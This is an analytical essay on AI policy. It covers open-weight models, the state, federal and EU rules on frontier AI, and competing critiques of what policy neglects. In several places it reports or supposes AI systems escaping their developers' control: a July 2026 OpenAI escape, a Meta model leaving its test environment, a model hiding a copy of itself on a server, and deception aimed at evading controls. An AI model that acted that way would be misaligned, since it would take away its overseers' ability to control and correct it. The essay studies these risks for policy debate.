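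Their strongest evidence of misuse comes from South Korea, where attackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The reports don't show that the attack would have been impossible with other software, so they don't establish how much open release added to the risk.

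The chairmen's main objection to the Chinese models is who makes them. They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building better American open models. This might reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws in important systems. But criminals could still download the Chinese models, and a powerful American open model could be just as useful to them, because the danger of misuse depends on what a model can do.

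The chairmen also say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 supports this, but only by a month.

### Whether past proposals covered existing open models

Defenders of open models often say that safety groups want to outlaw models that people already use. Safety advocates encouraged this suspicion in 2023, when some of them moved between the risks of existing models and those of future ones, and few said which future models they would allow people to publish. The proposals themselves are mostly narrower:

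| Proposal | What it covers | Open models that already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | not covered |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | licences for new models at least as good as the best available, as Howard describes it | not covered |
| SB 1047, 2024 | models that took over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | none was large enough |
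| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | release of advanced models in stages, as developers show they are safe | smaller models treated separately |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | training above 10²⁴ operations, with approval needed above 10²² | people could keep using them, with limits on further training |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | superintelligence, and a pause at 10²⁵ operations | unclear under the early definition |
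| Amodei's testing proposal, 2026 | sufficiently capable models before release | not covered |

The MIRI draft comes closest to supporting the claim, because without an exemption nobody could train a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3, even if it was no more capable than the original. A company whose business is publishing such models would reasonably see this as a ban on its work. The early wording of the Sanders–Casar bill might also cover published models if a court decided any of them matched human performance.

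In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. They object to regulating all open models as one category, and want developers to publish advanced models only when there is good evidence that the risks are manageable. Their approach would restrict some future releases without affecting the small models that most hobbyists use.

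Safety groups have not generally tried to outlaw existing open models, but some of their proposals would stop developers from making more models like them.

### What fears of misuse and misalignment each require

Someone who mainly fears misuse can support building a model and oppose publishing it without contradiction. The developer of a closed model can refuse a terrorist's request, and a good safeguard removes much of the danger while leaving most of the benefit. This reason for treating open and closed models differently will weaken if developers get better at filtering dangerous knowledge out of open models.

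Keeping model weights closed offers less protection against misalignment than against misuse. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, with eight percentage points from misaligned systems that escape their developers and two from criminals using published models. Banning the publication of weights would remove at most the two points from criminals and leave the other eight.

Someone who fears advanced AI still has some reason to oppose publishing a model's weights. If the developer discovers after release that the model is dangerous, it can't recall the copies. Publication also lets more people run more agents, which creates more chances for one to cause harm. And the weights would give anyone who wanted to break a future ban a better starting point. These risks add to those of training the model, which remain even if the developer keeps the weights private.

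The MIRI draft addresses the fear of misalignment because it limits training whether or not a developer plans to publish the model. Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models for alignment also addresses misalignment, but a test before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July. His later call to pace frontier development addresses that gap more directly. A developer that warned of extinction through loss of control but asked only for restrictions on open models would leave its own most dangerous work unrestricted.

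## The charge that policy targets the wrong harms

Critics often say that AI policy guards against the wrong danger, but they disagree about which danger it is missing. At least four complaints share this wording:

- Policy chases speculative extinction and neglects present harms such as job loss, surveillance and fraud. The law professor Ryan Calo said this in 2023. Newport holds a version of it, and so do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.
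- Policy polices misuse and neglects misalignment. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI hold this view.
- Policy tests models at release and neglects what happens inside companies before then. IFP and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, have both written about this gap.
- Policy aims to beat rival states and neglects dangers that all states share. The drafters of the MIRI treaty say this about the race to superintelligence.

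A legislator can't satisfy all these critics at once. Calo thinks extinction gets too much attention and Soares thinks it gets too little.

### What current rules and commitments cover

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals only with catastrophes. These are, roughly, single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To count, an incident must also involve an AI model that helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control.

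A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles these risks. The framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, as well as decisions to release it (Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, these summaries are confidential, and legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill.

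New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows some of California's definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes two ways it is stricter. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and a new state office can write further rules. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text dropped the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

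The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers report to regulators under the Act, whereas California makes them publish much of the same information.

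In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

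Three months before the accord, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

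| Measure | Harms addressed | Stage of development covered | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by AI, loss of control | release and extensive internal use | none; fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | much the same | registration before development, safety plans, incident reports | none on safety grounds; fines |
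| EU duties for general-purpose models | systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | the whole life of a model sold in the EU | regulators can restrict or recall a model in the EU, but have no clear power over training |
| White House accord | cyber, biological and chemical threats, misalignment, unintended hacking | training and deployment | none; voluntary |
| Amodei's June proposals | cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research; separate measures for jobs and civil liberties | testing before release, incident reports | government could block or reverse a release, but not stop training |

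All five measures address misalignment in some form, but none clearly lets a government halt a training run. Governments have other powers. Shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). That order restricted who could use finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

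### Present harms and speculative ones

Calo made the complaint about present harms in an essay for Undark, a few weeks after the 2023 statement on extinction. He accepted that most of the signatories were sincere. He argued that AI was already making biased decisions, helping governments and companies watch people, displacing workers and consuming a great deal of energy, and that fixing these problems would cost companies much more than responding to a distant threat. He predicted that action against extinction would consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

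That prediction was partly right. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are binding laws with fines, which is more than Calo expected, but most of what they require is paperwork. He also saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. That is harder to say with confidence after the July 2026 escape, although OpenAI did regain control.

His complaint that policy neglects present harms is harder to test, because the measures in the table are only part of AI policy. Other parts of the EU's AI Act forbid social scoring and some kinds of facial recognition, and restrict AI in hiring and lending. MultiState notes that New York passed several other AI laws in 2025, including rules for chatbots and for labelling synthetic media. These examples show that legislators can deal with both kinds of harm, but not that they have done enough about either. New York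 might have passed a stronger law on surveillance if it had not spent months negotiating the RAISE Act.

Experts don't agree on a single priority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks most concerned them over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. The centralisation of power followed with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. A government that concentrated on any one of these would ignore the main worries of most of the panel. The five-year period probably favoured harms that have already begun.

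### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Calo's argument assumes that attention is limited, so that talk of extinction leaves less for everything else. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or described its benefits.

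Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Because participants were randomly assigned their headlines, it is fairly safe to say that the headlines caused the increase in worry about catastrophe. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

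Participants in the experiments read a few headlines and then answered questions, so the results can't show what years of coverage do to people. The experiments measured what people said, but not how they voted or which causes they gave money to. They were also done before the panic of September 2026, when the warnings came from company staff and reached far more people.

The most important limit of the experiments is that they concern public attention rather than legislators' time. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but a committee that can hold only 20 hearings a year has to drop one to add another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than they can support. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more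 carefully counts them as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. A better test of those institutional effects would count hearings, bills and research grants before and after the extinction warnings of 2023.

The institutional version is also open to some doubt. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. The White House accord is a fair example of how that would look, though its text covers both past and future safety failures.

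Fear of immediate harms may even help the people who want a ban more than fear of extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Concern rose more when people heard about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper appeared ten months before Coxon's resignation, so it may understate the effect of an extinction warning from inside a company.

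### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, give present harms priority for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and the slow process of reorganising work around that product. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools cautiously because mistakes do serious damage and the law punishes them. People would therefore have time to adapt, they argue, even if laboratory progress were fast.

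They think this also makes catastrophic misalignment unlikely. A business would not normally let an AI system run something important before it had proved reliable at something smaller. They think people should focus on how much power they give a system, because the damage it can do depends more on that than on its intelligence. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative and think that, if AI is a normal technology, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more.

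They favor resilience, which means making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents, whatever the cause. They oppose policies that try to limit powerful AI to a few actors, because those policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. A ban on frontier development would have some of the same effects, so their argument counts against a ban. They also want governments to collect better evidence, including through incident reports, which makes much of SB 53 compatible with their view.

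The argument is weakest for AI companies, which can adopt their own models much faster than a hospital can. By May 2026, Claude was already writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. If automated research produces a dangerous system, it will happen in an organisation that adopts AI within weeks and has strong reasons to give it more freedom. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit some kinds of harm, but it wouldn't prevent an accident inside an AI laboratory.

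Newport also calls superintelligence a fantasy, but he argues that believing in it can cause real harm, because developers who think they are racing for humanity's future care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's July experiments to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if nothing changes.

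Newport's complaint is therefore about reckless experiments as much as about neglected workers or victims of fraud. He blames the recklessness on the eccentric beliefs of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Mascellino reports that Meta has also disclosed that a model got outside its test environment. Ordinary competition may explain more of this than Newport allows. He wants someone to intervene in a few companies and leave the rest of AI research alone, including the many systems, such as protein models, that owe little to large language models.

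The complaint that worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms doesn't settle whether to ban advanced AI. One of Calo's readers pointed out that stopping AI development would also avoid the harms on his list. The complaint counts against a ban only if the danger of extinction is also too small to act on, a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor defend and Calo mostly asserts. Someone who accepts that claim might still want narrower bans, for example on facial recognition in public places.

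### Misuse and misalignment

Soares's dinner with an elected official illustrates this complaint, since the guests warned about misuse while the official was already worrying about superintelligence. Some policy does emphasize misuse. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes the American approach as built around cybersecurity and opposed to mandatory licensing. But the laws also cover misalignment. Under the RAISE Act, a developer may have to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

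Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they leave a lot out. Suppose a model hides a copy of itself on a company server during routine work, and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later. Nobody is hurt, so the developer would have to report the incident only if it decided the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A developer that wanted to avoid publicity could persuade itself the risk had not. California had already narrowed some of its incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

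A law can also cover misalignment even if no one knows how to enforce it. Testers can roughly measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Testing whether a model would turn against its developers is much harder, because a capable model might behave well until it had a chance to do otherwise. Existing rules therefore do more about misuse than about misalignment, even when they give both equal weight. Amodei has seen a related problem in Anthropic's own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little.

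Narayanan and Kapoor would aim both kinds of rule at the defences a thief has to get past, such as email filters and bank checks, rather than at the model. A request for a polite email to an accountant doesn't show whether the sender is a customer or a thief, so no amount of training will make a model refuse only the thief. Such defences work well against fraud, but they offer little protection against a misaligned system that can look for weaknesses in all of them at once.

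This complaint supports a ban more directly than the other three. If misalignment is the main danger and no test can rule it out, then controlling customers and refusing harmful requests won't help, and the remaining option is to limit what developers build. The case for a ban also assumes that alignment methods won't be ready in time. Someone who expects good tests within two years could make the same complaint and ask for a pause instead.

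### Before a model's release

For a long time, most policy proposals started at a model's release. In April 2025, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing the models that companies use internally. The case for governing these models has become much stronger since. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July 2026 escape, so a release test would not have covered it.

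IFP also warns that if automated research speeds up a leading company's progress, the gap between the models it uses internally and the ones it sells will grow. Even if no model escaped, the company could then have a large advantage over everyone else in business, hacking or persuasion, and no release would reveal it. IFP calls this speculative but points out that companies have often used such imbalances to do widespread harm.

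The charge that policy ignores internal use is no longer accurate. SB 53 requires the quarterly summaries, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that incident reports in New York must state whether a model's internal use was involved. The White House accord covers training as well as deployment. But these measures lack speed and force. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps in ability like the one that came with Claude Mythos Preview would occur every week or even every day. At one a week, about 13 would occur between one Californian summary and the next.

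Secrecy is a problem too. The federal government has its own voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, which follows from an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the process. Until the administration does, outsiders can't check whether it covers internal use.

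Amodei's June proposals have the same gap. They include automated AI research among the four dangers to test for, but if a model fails, the government only blocks its release. The developer could still keep the model in the laboratory and use it to build the next one. Blocking the release of a model that is dangerous because it speeds up research might even make things worse, since the company would have nothing to do with its chips except more research. Amodei's September proposal to put outside evaluators inside the company would help them notice this internal use, but would not by itself let them stop it.

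This complaint supports rules that apply before a model is released, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be. A ban on training would fill the gap, and so would requiring developers to get a licence before training or giving inspectors the power to suspend experiments. IFP agrees with the complaint but prefers much milder measures. It wants Congress to require transparency about automated research and to give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. The complaint does count against a ban that covers only selling or publishing dangerous models, because their developers could still use them.

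### Rival states and shared dangers

American officials have been open about wanting to win in AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke about American leadership and the rejection of global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes a similar observation about *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

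The description fits part of the essay, where Amodei calls for democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines. But he also wants coalition members to use compatible safety tests and track terrorists together, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Yet an official in Beijing who believed the comparison with swordsmen would conclude that China must not fall behind, and would find it very hard to trust a coalition designed to make China fall behind.

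Beating a rival can also serve a shared interest. IFP recommends tighter chip controls alongside a dialogue with China, arguing that a longer American lead would give more time to manage the risks of automated research. That is true only if the United States uses some of its lead to go more slowly, which a government intent on protecting every month of advantage will never do.

The two countries' fears overlap more than their speeches suggest. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that the Emirati company G42 increases its scrutiny as a model becomes more capable. GCSP sees in these measures, and in the EU's, a shared instinct to test for the same few dangers before releasing a model. These measures don't commit anyone to stop, but negotiators can start from them without either side having to admit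 it is behind.

People who make this complaint should want an agreement with China, but either shared tests or a joint ban would address their concern. The complaint gives little support to a ban in one country, because other countries could still create the shared danger. It also weakens the objection that a joint ban would let China win, at least for anyone who expects superintelligence to kill its owners.

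### Losing influence without misuse or revolt

The complaints about misuse, misalignment and release are all about events, such as an attack or an escape. Some researchers think people could lose control of their future without any such event. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) answered that people think it comes from rogue AI, when it comes from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

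Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions can't function without people. Employers need workers, and companies need customers with wages. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep enough people content. If AI does this work more cheaply, each institution will need people less, and people's votes and spending will have less effect on what it does. The changes also reinforce one another. For instance, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to protect its citizens' jobs.

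This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked and no owner misused it. Each owner could be making a sensible decision, since a company that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose business to one that did.

Countries that live on oil money are a rough precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing ordinary people, and many are less answerable to the public as a result. But Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive the change. People who can still vote could also tax AI companies and share out the money, though Kulveit and his colleagues worry that voters might not act while they still had enough influence to make it work. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is more reassuring here than for laboratory accidents, because this process depends on hospitals, banks and ministries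 changing how they work.

A law with a threshold is poorly suited to catching a gradual loss of influence. Suppose that each year AI takes over a tenth of the work people still do. After ten years people would be doing about 35% of what they do now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and after twenty years about 12%. A regulator watching for a drop of 15% in one year would never see one. A compute threshold might not help either, because companies might replace much of this work using existing models, which they could keep adopting even if new training were halted.

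The usual condition for lifting a ban, scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable, has the same weakness. Even if the scientists were right, its owners could still use it to make everyone else unnecessary. The October 2025 statement also requires strong public support, which would at least let people consider this risk before the ban ended. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ends when a new department has staff and rules, so it doesn't give the public that chance.

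A better threshold for this danger would measure how much institutions still depend on people. Governments could track the share of income that goes to workers, the share of tax that comes from individuals, and how many official decisions people actually make. As those numbers fell, governments could tax AI or reserve some decisions for people. Amodei's proposals for wage insurance and better statistics on job loss would be a start, as would his idea that anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI as good as the government's.

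The concern that people will gradually lose influence partly supports a ban, because AI that exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks would make this loss faster and harder to reverse. A ban on such systems would leave people with work that only they could do. But someone who mainly fears this loss would have to set the ban's threshold well below the level at which a model could cause a catastrophe, and would also need rules about how people use AI, even if the ban held.
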